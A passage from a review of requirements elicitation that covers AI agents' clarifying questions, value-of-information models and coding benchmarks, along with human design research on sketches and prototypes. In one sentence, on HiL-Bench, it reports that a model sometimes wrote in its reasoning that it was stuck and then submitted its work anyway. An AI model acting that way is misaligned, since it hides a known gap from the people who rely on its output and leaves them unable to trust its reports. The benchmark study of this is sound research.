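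These expectations may be wrong. Nobody carried out the projects, so the study doesn't show that an AI needs the longer version or that a colleague can manage with the shorter one. The participants also had older models in mind, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, and all worked at the same institution as the researchers. Some said that people often don't know clearly what they want at the start of a project, which extra instructions can't fix. Petridis and colleagues suggest that AI systems produce rough drafts to help, but haven't tested this.

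### What an exhaustive brief can hold

Suppose the clinic's manager writes a forty-page brief for an agent instead of being interviewed. She can include any unspoken requirement she remembers, and a good list of questions would remind her of the diary program. But she will probably leave out the need to remove a doctor from the site at short notice, because her staff might read the brief and guess that somebody is leaving.

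Tacit requirements are harder to put in a brief. If the manager asks the receptionist how she fills the diary, the brief will end up with the rule that each patient gets the first free slot. An agent that follows this rule exactly will build the wrong thing. Writing the rule more precisely won't help, but attaching six months of old diaries might, because a careful reader could notice that the receptionist keeps certain patients apart.

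The manager can't write down her reaction to a waiting list she has never considered. She can state a broader aim, such as keeping the diary full, and leave the method open, as the professionals did for their colleagues. She could answer a hundred hypothetical questions, but some of her answers would be guesses that she would abandon once she saw the page. The agent will treat those guesses like her firm requirements unless she marks them as guesses.

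A brief can record a dispute without settling it, for example by listing what the doctors and the receptionist each want from phone bookings and who will decide. But if the manager writes the brief alone, she may present her own view as the clinic's, and the agent will have no reason to suspect that anyone disagrees.

She can also tell the agent to stop and ask whenever it is unsure, but it may be confident in the receptionist's false rule and so not ask.

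## Clarifying questions asked by AI agents

After the clinic's manager hands over her brief, the agent can still ask clarifying questions to fill any gaps it notices. Each question takes some of her time, so the agent has to decide which gaps to ask about and which to fill with a guess.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if you get an answer before making it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea from 1960s decision theory to work out when an agent should ask a clarifying question.

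In their model, the agent has a belief *b*, which gives a probability *b(θ)* to each thing *θ* that the user might want. *U(θ, a)* measures how well an action *a* would serve a user who wants *θ*. If the agent acts now, the best result it can expect is

*V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)*

The sum covers everything the user might want, and the maximum picks out the best action. A question *q* has several possible answers *y*, and each answer would change the agent's belief to *bʸ*. The question is therefore worth

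*VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) V(bʸ) − V(b)*

The agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose the clinic's agent estimates a 0.7 chance that the manager wants patients to choose their doctor, and a 0.3 chance that she wants the site to assign whoever is free first. Building the wrong design means ten hours of rework, and asking takes half an hour. If the agent doesn't ask, it should build the first design and expect 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours of rework. A reliable answer avoids that rework, so asking saves two and a half hours on average.

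Now suppose the answer is right only 60% of the time. If the manager names the second design, its probability rises from 0.3 to

*(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.39*

The first design is still more likely, so the agent would build it whatever she said. The question takes half an hour and saves nothing. In this example, an answer has to be right more than 70% of the time to affect the design, and more than 75% of the time to be worth the half hour.

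An agent that completely trusted an answer that is right 60% of the time would do worse than one that never asked. It would build the wrong design 40% of the time and average four hours of rework instead of three. The clinic's receptionist creates this risk when she sincerely but wrongly says that she gives each patient the first open appointment.

A common alternative is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, such as 90%. But this ignores the stakes, so the agent will ask about a button's colour as readily as about the whole booking system. Dong and colleagues compared this approach with weighing the value of each question, using guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Weighing the value matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

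The user may also correct the agent without being asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility to the calculation. If the clinic's agent can show the manager a rough page after an hour, a wrong guess wastes only that hour. The expected loss is then 0.3 hours, which is less than the half hour it takes to ask, so the agent should start without asking and let her correct it.

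In a test of planning household tasks around a user's preferences, their agent satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents, which did not use this calculation, asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

However, the calculation covers only the possibilities the agent has thought of. If a waiting list isn't among them, asking about one appears to have no value. The model also assumes that the user already wants a particular *θ* before the agent asks, which isn't true when the requirement is still unformed.

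### Early interviews with real people

Researchers were already using language models to interview people about their preferences when most tasks given to the models were short. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) call their method generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GATE's objective rewards a system for matching what the user wants and penalizes it for the effort the user spends explaining.

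In "Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models", 388 people each had five minutes to convey their views on one of three subjects: which articles they liked, when it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what made an email address valid. Some answered questions from GPT-4. Others wrote their own prompt, and some people in the articles group labelled examples instead. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new articles, situations or addresses.

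Open-ended questions led to better predictions than people's own prompts did in the tasks about articles and email addresses, and to about equally good ones in the task about stealing bread. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and said the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. This is some of the best evidence that questions from an AI help real users, although participants didn't have to accept or reject a finished piece of work.

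### One hundred software commissions

Software commissions are a harder test, because the agent has to build something from the answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test based on 100 real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. The researchers left out design work that they couldn't judge objectively.

Each agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can inspect the files and ask any number of questions. A language model simulates the client and answers from the complete requirements, and another model checks each answer before the agent sees it. Once the agent stops asking, it has no more contact with the client. One copy of the agent then builds the software, while another answers questions about what the client wanted.

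A project passes only if the software passes every test. Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67 of 100 projects passing, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39. Li, Wang and colleagues also varied what two of the smaller models could learn from the client and when they could learn it.

| Projects passed, out of 100 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
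|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6 | 5 |
| Questions before coding | 49 | 39 |
| Questions allowed during coding | 26 | 13 |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

Asking questions before coding closed 62% of the gap between working with no contact and working with complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Some failures were not caused by missing information, since each model failed at least a quarter of the projects even with complete requirements.

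Agents also stopped asking too early, when the client had fully disclosed only 34–54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. A requirement counted as fully disclosed only if the client had given every important detail, so agents could sometimes work out the other requirements from partial answers or the project files. Agents also misunderstood some of what the client told them. When questioned about fully disclosed requirements, they answered 3–6% wrongly and another 2–15% incompletely.

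The simulated client was in some ways less helpful than a real one. It was instructed not to volunteer unrelated requirements and, when asked for everything, to ask the agent to pick a topic. A more talkative client might have revealed more. But the simulated client had access to all the requirements, and a second model checked its answers. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 answers, and 46% of those went from wrong to right. Real clients don't have anyone checking their answers, so agents should trust those answers less.

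The original conversations between clients and freelancers support asking early. On average, 69.2% of the requirements that were missing from the first request and emerged later did so in the first quarter of the conversation. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that the timestamps don't show when the freelancers began building. About three in ten of these requirements emerged after the first quarter, and a freelancer who had stopped listening by then would have missed them.

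Some clients changed their requirements during the job, and the researchers gave the simulated client the final version. The simulated client therefore started with requirements it had not yet stated, whereas the real client had not yet formed them.

Surprisingly, agents did much worse when they could keep asking questions during coding. There were 30 projects that GPT-5.6 Luna passed only when it asked all its questions before coding, and seven that it passed only when it could ask throughout. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 29 and three. Both models also understood the requirements less well when they could ask throughout. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents confused earlier assumptions with newer answers.

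Agents that could ask during coding were also free to ask everything at the start, so the result shows that they used this freedom badly, not that later answers are useless. The test covered only two smaller models and a simulated client, so it can't settle the long-running debate about whether people should specify software fully before building it.

### When agents ask and what they miss

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates three skills an agent needs: noticing that information is missing, asking a question that targets it, and using the answer. When information was removed from descriptions of software bugs, agents performed up to 74% better if they interacted with the user than if they worked alone. Other tests suggest that noticing the missing information is often the hardest part.

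Agents usually have to explore a task's environment before they can notice what information is missing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, was to find the number of "quick" pit stops in motor races, with no definition of "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task.

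This fits the SWE-Clar result, because agents there could inspect the project files before asking. The two tests suggest that an agent should look first, then ask, then build. However, Trinh and colleagues deliberately chose gaps that show up only once work has started, so agents might find more gaps from the written request alone in ordinary jobs.

The models also differed in how often they asked questions and how well they targeted them. The table covers the database tasks. A model passed a task if any of its three attempts succeeded.

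| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap | Passed when it had to ask | Passed with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 39% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 35% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 17% | 86% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 5% | 86% |

An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, so each additional gap made failure more likely. An agent with an independent 61% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four only about 14% of the time.

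On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of the gaps or passed more than 9% of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues think the models relied on common engineering practice to make confident guesses. The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed, wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, and submitted its work anyway.

AI models ask about some kinds of missing information much more often than others. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems. Without extended reasoning, three of the five models asked about every missing rule on numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print, and about two-thirds of missing units. But no model asked about more than an eighth of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie, or more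 than a sixth of the gaps in what a collection contains or how it changes. These fractions suggest that some categories had only a few cases, so the exact rates may not mean much.

The pattern still makes sense. A programmer has to choose how many decimal places to print, which draws attention to the missing rule. But a program that sorts patients by appointment time will run without anyone deciding how to order patients with the same time.

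Most models in this test also asked too few questions. The problems needed about 1.6 on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2, but many of its questions missed the important gaps. When a problem had two gaps, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. Extended reasoning did not improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions. Most of these models are from 2025, but the newer ones in SWE-Clar also failed to uncover many requirements, even though they were instructed to clarify important details.

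Agents can also ask too many questions. *Turning Intent into Specifications*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, introduces SpecBench, a test built from 50 software projects and 48 simulated users. The agent can read a summary of the user's past conversations and ask up to five or ten questions. In one part of the test, it then predicts the user's answers to 80 design questions. Gemini CLI stopped asking early in 17% of these runs and gained the least from asking. Claude Code and Cursor CLI nearly always asked as many questions as they were allowed. That was reasonable with 80 answers to predict, but they did much the same when writing a specification, where extra questions helped little.

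Wang and colleagues' agent, Buddy, first tries to answer each design question itself. It creates three simulated users, each given a different amount of information about the real user, and settles a choice only if all three confidently agree. It then asks the real user about the rest. Buddy's specifications scored 4.28 out of 5, barely ahead of Claude Code's 4.24, but Buddy asked far fewer questions.

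Wang and colleagues acknowledge that inferring answers from past conversations is risky. Someone who wanted a minimal personal website may want a dashboard full of features at work. If the agent doesn't ask, the user may never see that it made a choice. SpecBench excludes design questions on which the user has no strong preference, so it can't show how agents handle many of the requirements that users haven't formed yet.

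### Interviews that follow a list of topics

An agent that often fails to notice gaps may do better with a list of topics to check. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes OntoAgent, an interviewer that uses a tree of topics. For websites, the top-level topics are interaction, content and style. Interaction might include search, which in turn might include filtering and sorting. People chose the top level, and a language model filled in the rest from descriptions of other websites.

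OntoAgent ranks the topics by how closely they relate to the client's request and updates the ranking after each answer. If the client says they don't need a login, it drops every question about logins. If several questions in a row on one aspect turn up nothing, it asks whether the client has any other requirements of that kind and, if not, moves on.

In 101 simulated website projects, OntoAgent uncovered 69% of the requirements that the request had left out, compared with 52% for the best interviewer without a tree. With only basic instructions, the underlying model uncovered 13%. Giving it the tree raised this to 41%, and adding the ranking and pruning raised it to 69%. These results are consistent with the earlier experiment in which novices with a structured list outperformed experienced interviewers without one.

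OntoAgent's advantage was mostly in style, where it found 55% of the missing requirements and the best alternative found 17%. The two were about equal on content. Interviewers without a tree apparently rarely ask how a site should look.

A list is also limited to topics that came up in earlier projects, so it would probably cover the clinic's waiting list but not the doctor who is about to leave. More examples don't always help. When Jin and colleagues built the tree from 20 websites of each type instead of 15, the agent took longer to reach the important questions.

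Six students also tried OntoAgent while playing clients in two prepared scenarios, a salon and a ski resort. They rated its effectiveness 5.87 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the best alternative. These ratings are encouraging, but none of the students was going to use the finished system.

### Questions while the user is typing

An assistant can also ask questions before the user has finished writing the request. In *Interactive Prompting Assistant*, Le, Le-Anh and colleagues (2026) built one that uses a small, inexpensive model to read every word as the user types and look for signs of a problem. When the signs are strong enough, a larger model reads the text so far and either writes a question or does nothing. For example, if someone lists the payment methods for an online shop and moves on, the assistant might ask what should happen when a payment fails.

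Le and colleagues tested this on 100 HiL-Bench programming tasks, using three language models to simulate the people who write the prompts. The researchers counted how many of the 353 gaps each model tried to address, whether or not the attempt was correct.

| Help given to the author | Gaps addressed |
|---|---|
| None | 16–31% |
| Questions while typing | 29–52% |
| Questions after finishing | 63–75% |
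| Both | 76–80% |

Questions asked while the user was still typing the prompt were less effective than questions asked afterwards, which is unsurprising because the assistant had seen only part of the prompt. Asking at both times improved results by 4.5 to 13 percentage points over asking only afterwards.

The early questions worked mainly as reminders. The assistant got missing information added in 20–43% of the cases where an author working alone had left it out, but it prompted attempts to fix ambiguities or contradictions in only 9–10% of cases. The simulated authors acted on at least 94% of the assistant's questions, but a real person interrupted mid-sentence may be less patient.

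### Which requirements questions can reach

Questions work best for unspoken requirements, because the user already has the answer. The clinic's manager can name the diary program as soon as the agent asks where bookings go now. She may also be more open with an agent than with a designer. If she is typing alone in her office, her staff won't hear her mention that a doctor is leaving. The main difficulty is getting the agent to notice that a requirement is missing. Exploring the clinic's files or following a list of topics can help.

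Tacit requirements are harder to elicit, and most of these tests reveal little about them because a simulated user can usually put its requirements into words. OntoAgent's results on style, for example, come from simulated clients that can state the colour scheme they want, whereas the theatre director could only say "classy". Direct questions would work even less well with the receptionist, who would repeat her false account of the rule, so the agent would do better to ask for her old diaries.

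A question can bring up a requirement the user hasn't worked out yet without settling it. If the agent asks whether patients should be able to join a waiting list, the manager will at least start thinking about it. Participants in the GATE experiment likewise started thinking about points they hadn't considered. But the manager's first answer may be a guess, so the agent should make that part of the site easy to change.

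An agent that questions only the manager can easily miss a disputed requirement. She can say how many appointments to keep for phone callers and not mention that the doctors object. HiL-Bench includes contradictory instructions, but it records one correct resolution for each, so they are more like mistakes in a brief than disagreements between people. The agent could ask the manager who else has to accept the site and whether they would give the same number. Her answer might reveal the dispute, but the agent would still need to hear from the doctors and the receptionist.

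## Drafts and prototypes in human design

Questions can only cover what someone involved has already thought of. A draft usually has features that nobody chose on purpose, and the client can react to those too.

### How a draft brings out a requirement

Suppose the clinic's designer sketches the booking page on paper and lists the doctors alphabetically, without thinking of this as a decision. The manager dislikes that Dr Abbott, who has no free appointments until May, comes first. When the designer asks why, the manager says patients should see whoever is free soonest at the top of the list, which is a new requirement. To arrive at it, she had to notice a feature that nobody had intended, judge it, and explain her judgement well enough for the designer to write down a rule. If she had only said that the page looked wrong, the designer would have had to work out the rule alone.

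Design researchers call the first step an unexpected discovery. Suwa, Gero and Purcell (2000), in *Unexpected discoveries and S-invention of design requirements*, analysed a design session by one practising architect. They counted a discovery whenever he noticed a visual or spatial feature of his sketch that he hadn't intended when he drew it. In about half of the process, discoveries led him to new requirements, and having a new requirement tended to make him notice more in the sketch. Similarly, once the clinic's manager wants the soonest appointment first, she may notice that the sketch doesn't show when each doctor is next free.

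In an earlier study, *The Roles of Sketches in Early Conceptual Design Processes*, the same researchers (Suwa, Gero and Purcell, 1998) looked closely at how an architect uses his drawings. The architect, who had more than 20 years' experience, spent 45 minutes designing an art museum on tracing paper. He then watched a video of himself and reported what he had been thinking as he drew each stroke. He had calculated that the museum needed 40,000 square feet and the car park 80,000, and he drew the museum by halving the car park's rectangle. This made the museum long and narrow, although his calculation had set only its area.

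The researchers divided the designer's report into 250 segments and recorded when he drew, looked back at earlier marks, noticed a shape or position, or thought about a function such as the view. For 32% of the session, how often he noticed things rose and fell only with how often he looked back at old marks. For another 16%, it rose and fell only with how often he drew new ones. He thought often about function only after a stretch of looking and noticing. If clients view drafts in the same way, a manager who approves a sketch after a glance will miss things she would have noticed on a second look.

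Each study covers a single architect, and some of the matching stretches in the museum session were short enough to be coincidences. The museum design was an exercise, so no client accepted or refused the requirements the architect came up with. A designer who discovers something in a sketch still has to ask the client whether it matters.

### Problem and solution developing together

The back-and-forth between requirements and sketches is an example of co-evolution, in which a designer's understanding of the problem and ideas for a solution change each other. *Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) studied this by giving nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The designers worked alone and thought aloud. When they asked for information, the experimenter gave them sheets with client interviews,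 a passenger survey or technical details.

Several facts about newspapers were scattered through these sheets. Newspapers made up 40% of what was in the bins, passengers left them on luggage racks, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway was thinking about recycling. All nine designers put the facts together and decided to keep newspapers out of the bins. Dorst and Cross describe the process in a model that can be written as

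*P(t+1) → S(t+1) → S(t+2) → P(t+2)*

*P* is the designer's current understanding of the problem, and *S* is the current state of the solution. The designer finds a pattern in the problem, which suggests part of a solution. They develop that part, perhaps into a newspaper rack, and then reconsider the problem in light of it.

All nine thought the idea was original, but 21 students given the same assignment in an earlier study had also come up with it. Apparently, anyone with the right facts could find this requirement, whether or not a client saw a draft.

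After 26 minutes, another designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He asked about the train's toilets and was shocked to learn that they already emptied onto the track through a hole. He decided to change that too, started designing a container that would suck in and compress the litter, and asked to talk to the railway about how he was interpreting the assignment. The request was sensible because he had added a requirement that the railway had never mentioned and might not want to pay for.

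It is less clear whether designers should start with solutions. *Solution driven versus problem driven design* (Kruger and Cross, 2006) reexamines the same nine sessions and identifies three designers who concentrated on generating solutions and three who concentrated on defining the problem. Judges gave the solution-driven designers higher average marks for creativity (5.9 out of 10, compared with 5.1) but lower marks overall (4.6, compared with 5.2). The overall difference could easily be chance, because it is small, each group had only three designers, and the solution-driven designers' overall marks ranged from 3.4 to 6.6.

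*Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that co-evolution also occurred regularly outside the laboratory, in a professional design team. The team leader often started it, and it tended to occur when people expressed uncertainty. This shows that the process is common, but not that it leads designers to requirements their clients would recognise.

### Sketches, prototypes and finished versions

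A draft can only bring out reactions to what it shows. The table applies this to the clinic.

| Version | What people can judge | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Paper sketch | Which information appears, and in what order | Whether booking on a phone is awkward |
| Clickable prototype | Whether they can complete a booking | How a full week of bookings works out |
| Prototype filled with a trial week | Whether reception could manage that diary | What patients do when nobody is watching |
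| Finished site in use | What happens to patients and the phone line | How a different design would have done |

The receptionist would probably approve the sketch and the clickable prototype, and object only during the trial week. The finished site could reveal more problems, such as older patients giving up on it and walking in, but by then changes take more work.

Even a usable version may leave out the situation that matters. At DNV, for example, regular tests of the new software didn't show its developers how the ship surveyors worked.

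The form of a draft can also affect what people say about the idea behind it. In *Does Prototype Format Influence Stakeholder Design Input?*, Deininger, Daly and colleagues showed medical practitioners a sketch, a cardboard mock-up, a computer model and a 3D-printed model of the same device for inserting contraceptive implants, and the format influenced their feedback. *Prototyping for context* (Deininger, Daly and colleagues, 2020), a later field study with medical professionals in Ghana, also examined prototype quality, which can change how people perceive a new concept. Designers therefore have the same difficulty with drafts as with the wording of questions. If the manager dislikes a rough sketch, the designer should check whether she would also dislike a neater version of the same page.

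### Specifying first or building first

If drafts bring out requirements, perhaps a team should start building right away. Software engineers have debated this for decades, and *Specify First or Build First?* by Kwan and Berry sets out both sides.

People who want to specify first argue that it makes no sense to start programming before you know what to program, and that an error costs about 200 times as much to fix after release as it does while requirements are being worked out. People who want to build first reply that requirements keep changing no matter how carefully anyone writes them down. The first group answers that requirements change mainly because nobody worked out the details. The second prefers methods designed for change, in which a team produces a new working version every few weeks. But reworking old code is unpleasant, so teams using these methods put it off, and the delay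 makes the rework harder.

Much of this depends on why the requirements change. If the clinic's manager forgot to mention the diary program, a better interview would have saved the team some rework. If she wants a waiting list only because she has now seen one, a better interview might not have helped. But she might have reacted the same way to a sketch, so the team may not have needed to write any code.

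### An experiment with seven student teams

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt compared writing specifications with building prototypes at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1982. Seven teams of two or three students had ten weeks to build the same program, which estimates the cost of a software project. Four teams had to present a requirements specification in week three and a design specification in week six. The other three wrote neither document but had to demonstrate a prototype in week five. The course leaders commented on the specifications and prototypes and later scored the finished programs.

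*Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) reports a 1990 follow-up at Aalborg University in which two more teams built the same program using a mixture of both methods.

| Team average | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Mixed (2 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Functionality, out of 10 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
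| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

At UCLA, the prototyping teams worked about 45% fewer hours and wrote about 40% less code than the specifying teams. Their programs were easier to learn and use, but did less and gave less protection against crashes and lost data. Both groups had the same total score on these four qualities, 18.2. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs, with parts that were easier to fit together.

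The 45% figure probably overstates how much work prototyping saves. The prototyping teams had two fewer documents to write, and their members had more programming experience, 53 months on average compared with 36. The teams were also slightly smaller. Per person, they worked about a third fewer hours than the specifying teams.

The teams also responded differently to new ideas. According to Kwan and Berry, a specifying team would readily accept a proposed feature because it was just another sentence in the document, while a prototyping team would promise to add it only if there was time. The prototyping teams seemed to understand better how much work a feature would take. A client could use that to decide which features are worth paying for.

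Neither experiment counted how many requirements the teams discovered. A published book supplied the program's calculations, so the teams mainly had to design the user interface, which took up at least two-thirds of the code. This favours prototypes, because it is hard to describe in writing how a screen will feel to use. The results might differ for a program with simple screens and complicated rules.

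The Aalborg teams followed Boehm's Spiral Model. In each cycle, a team identifies the biggest risks to the project and chooses a specification or a prototype to deal with them. Their programs scored higher on all four measures, but the teams also spent the most hours. The students had better programming tools and fewer other courses, and two of the three people who scored the programs had supervised them. Mathiassen and colleagues accept that the scores are hard to compare across the two experiments. They put more weight on the pattern that the mixed teams had no obvious weak point, but this comes from only two teams.

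Their explanation is that each method creates a need for the other. A specification simplifies the world, so it may contain false assumptions that only an experiment will expose. Experiments produce a lot of new information, which somebody has to analyse. At the clinic, the trial week that exposes the receptionist's false rule might also produce thirty other complaints, and the designer would have to work out which are requirements.

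Berry and Wing (1984) conjecture in *Specifying and Prototyping* that both methods succeed because the team is solving the problem for the second time when it writes the final program. If they are right, some of the benefit of a prototype comes from what programmers learn by building it, even if the client never sees it. The UCLA experiment can't separate this benefit from that of showing the prototype to someone, because every prototyping team showed its prototype to the course leaders.

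### Evidence from commercial projects

Surveys of companies can cover larger projects than student experiments can. For *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices* (2003), MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues surveyed 29 projects at Hewlett-Packard, which typically involved nine people and took 14 months. They asked managers how much of the product was working when customers saw the first prototype.

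Projects that showed customers a prototype earlier had fewer defects and higher productivity. In the study's statistical model, showing it when 20% of the functions were ready, instead of 40%, was associated with 27% fewer customer-reported defects and with 26.5 lines of new code per person per day instead of 18.1.

Teams that began coding with a more complete list of features were also more productive, but this relationship disappeared once the analysis accounted for early prototypes and daily builds (assembling the whole program every day). MacCormack and colleagues suggest that an early prototype can get customers to supply the information a specification would normally contain.

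The survey doesn't directly show that prototypes are a good way to elicit requirements, because it measured defects and lines of code, not requirements. Twenty-nine projects are also too few to reliably separate the effects of eight practices. A team with attentive customers may also find it easier both to show them an early version and to avoid defects.

Kwan and Berry describe an earlier survey of 29 products from 17 internet software companies, in which a panel of fourteen industry observers rated the products' quality. Products that got customer feedback earlier tended to be better, as did those whose developers put more effort into the overall structure of the software. Companies reported afterwards how complete each product had been at each stage, and may have misremembered. The researchers chose this market because it was unpredictable, and early feedback may matter less where customers'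 needs are stable.

### The case for long study

Kwan and Berry also collected evidence that a long period of study is worthwhile. In a set of 25 NASA projects, spending 4% of the development cost on initial study was associated with budget overruns as high as 165%, and spending 23% with overruns as low as 20%. Kwan and Berry think more study probably both prevented expensive mistakes about requirements and produced more realistic budgets, which would reduce overruns even if the projects cost just as much.

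One of their cases concerns a drawing program that a student, Lihua Ou, wrote for Berry. She planned to spend two months on requirements and seven on programming, testing and unexpected problems. Berry insisted on more work on the requirements, and they ended up taking nearly five months and eleven versions of the user's manual. The rest took only about four months, so she finished on time, and she also got the program running on a second operating system.

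This case is better evidence for a long exchange with the client before coding than for getting everything right in writing at the first attempt. Berry had already used prototypes by earlier students, so he knew what he wanted. The manual was also a kind of draft. Berry could read it, imagine using the program, and raise objections, and some of the revisions were extensive.

Arnis Daugulis led a team that wrote requirements for a national power plant control system. The project twice lacked the money to start building, and the team used each delay to revise the requirements. While writing the second version, the analysts realised that the first would have led to a disastrous project. For the third, they decided to use existing software instead of having everything written from scratch. The finished system stayed within budget, though it was almost six months late. The team found serious problems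 by revising a written document, without building a prototype. But few clients would want to wait that long, because work on the requirements took more than half of the project's 32 months.

### Iterating under time pressure

Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, in *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, tested whether designers with a tight deadline should make drafts or spend all their time on the final version. They asked 28 students to build a container that would protect a raw egg when dropped. Each student had 25 minutes to design the container, then 15 minutes to build the final version from fresh materials. The researchers gave half the students a carton of eggs and encouraged them to test their designs several times. The others got a single egg, which they had to save for the final drop.

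| Average height the egg survived | Tested along the way | No tests |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 6.1 feet | 3.3 feet |
| Had done an egg drop before | 8.7 feet | 3.8 feet |
| Had never done one | 4.3 feet | 2.8 feet |

Newcomers who could test their designs did about as well as experienced students who couldn't. Because the experiment only compared testing with no testing, it doesn't show how many rounds of testing are worth the time. Many students also just refined their first idea, though comparing several designs at once might have changed that.

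The tests did lead to unexpected discoveries. One student hadn't realised how hard her container would hit the ground, and another learned that his wouldn't fall straight. But these discoveries were about how the containers fell. The goal was fixed from the start, and there was no client whose wishes the tests could reveal. Dow and colleagues point out that in real projects people often define the brief as they work. Their experiment is good evidence that testing drafts helps people reach a known goal, but it offers little evidence on whether drafts help people discover what the goal should be.

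A failed test doesn't always show what went wrong. In an egg-drop exercise, one student's egg kept breaking at low heights, and he added a platform and a parachute but kept the wooden frame that was probably cracking it. When a client rejects draft after draft but can't say why, a designer can likewise change other features and keep the one the client dislikes.

### Counting what drafts reveal

The experiments and surveys on prototyping mostly measured the quality of the product or the work that went into it. A team can improve both without learning anything new about what the client wants, so counting newly discovered requirements would give more direct evidence of elicitation. The study in which an architect's discoveries led to new requirements, and new requirements to further discoveries, comes close to providing this evidence, but it followed only one person.

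Kwan and Berry also describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams each specified a gateway that decides whether to send messages over a secure or an insecure line. One team used conventional methods, and the other also described at least the security functions in a formal language, which is precise enough for software to check. The second team asked the customer about 60 questions, compared with about 40 from the first, and a larger share of them concerned data and exceptional situations. Its work took about 25% more effort. This suggests that writing a precise specification can reveal gaps much as a draft does, at least to the people writing it, but only one team used each approach.

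Paper prototypes are rough drawings of screens that people pretend to use. Chuniversiteit, a blog that summarises software research, describes a study in which a fifth of the teams added requirements after trying paper prototypes, including some for core functions. Some teams changed requirements because they understood the product better, and a couple removed ones that wouldn't have worked. These are direct signs that the prototypes helped elicit requirements, but they don't show whether the teams would have found the same requirements by spending the time on another interview. To find out, researchers could give some clients a prototype and others a longer interview, then count how many of the new requirements each group still insisted on when the work was delivered.

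## Drafts, examples and explanations from AI agents

An AI agent can build a rough booking page in minutes, so the clinic's manager could react to one before answering many questions. Suppose the agent asks whether the page should check the clinic's diary constantly or once a night. She doesn't know, and seeing both versions wouldn't help because they look the same. When the agent explains that nightly checks could let a patient book an appointment that reception gave to somebody else that afternoon, she insists on constant checks. She didn't need an explanation of the waiting list, which she wanted as soon as she saw it.

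### What unlocks a preference

Saracay and colleagues built these differences into COPREF, a model of a user who starts with few preferences and forms more while talking to an agent. The user is shopping for a target item, such as a pair of hiking boots, with features such as price, width and tread depth. *Sₜ* stands for the set of features on which the shopper has formed a preference by turn *t* of the conversation. Each message from the agent can add to it:

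*Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ {f : the message raises feature f in a way that unlocks it}*

At the end, the shopper judges the agent's recommendations only by the features in this set. Someone who has never thought about width can't tell the right boots from a similar pair that would pinch, even if the agent recommends both.

A feature's type determines what unlocks it. COPREF borrows three types from information economics, where they describe what a buyer needs to judge a product.

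| Type of feature | What the user needs | What unlocks it | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Only a prompt | A question, an example or an explanation | Which diary program reception uses |
| Experience | Something to look at or compare | An example | Whether patients can join a waiting list |
| Credence | Knowledge they lack | An explanation | How often the page checks the diary |

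Requirements about search features are unspoken, and those about credence features are unformed. Requirements about experience features can be either, so COPREF treats the receptionist's rule for spacing out patients the same way as the manager's wish for a waiting list.

Saracay and colleagues checked the model by asking 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Participants considered ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, they could state a preference immediately, or ask for examples or a technical explanation and then try again. They stated a preference 85% of the time after examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations.

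These rates may overstate how much the help achieved. Any written preference counted, however weak, and nobody had to buy the sweater. Some people might also have come up with an answer if the researchers had simply repeated the question. People needed help with different things, which matters more for agents than the rates do. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same type for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what to ask, show and explain.

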